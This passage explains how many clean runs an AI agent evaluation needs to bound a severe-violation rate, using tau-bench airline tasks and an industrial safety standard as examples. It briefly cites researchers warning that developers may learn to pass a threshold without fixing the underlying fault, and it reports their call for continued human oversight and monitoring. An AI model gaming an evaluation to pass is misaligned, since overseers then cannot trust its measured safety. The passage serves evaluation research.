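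It is hard to prove that an agent meets a strict threshold. If it commits no severe violation in n independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench make 130 runs, so a perfect record would rule out only rates above about 2.3%, and the evidence would be weaker than that because repeated runs of one task aren't independent. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs. The strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires a rarely used safety system to fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and showing a rate that low would take about 30,000 clean runs.

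Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers may also learn to meet a threshold without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers would therefore require a passing score for deployment and keep human oversight and monitoring afterwards.
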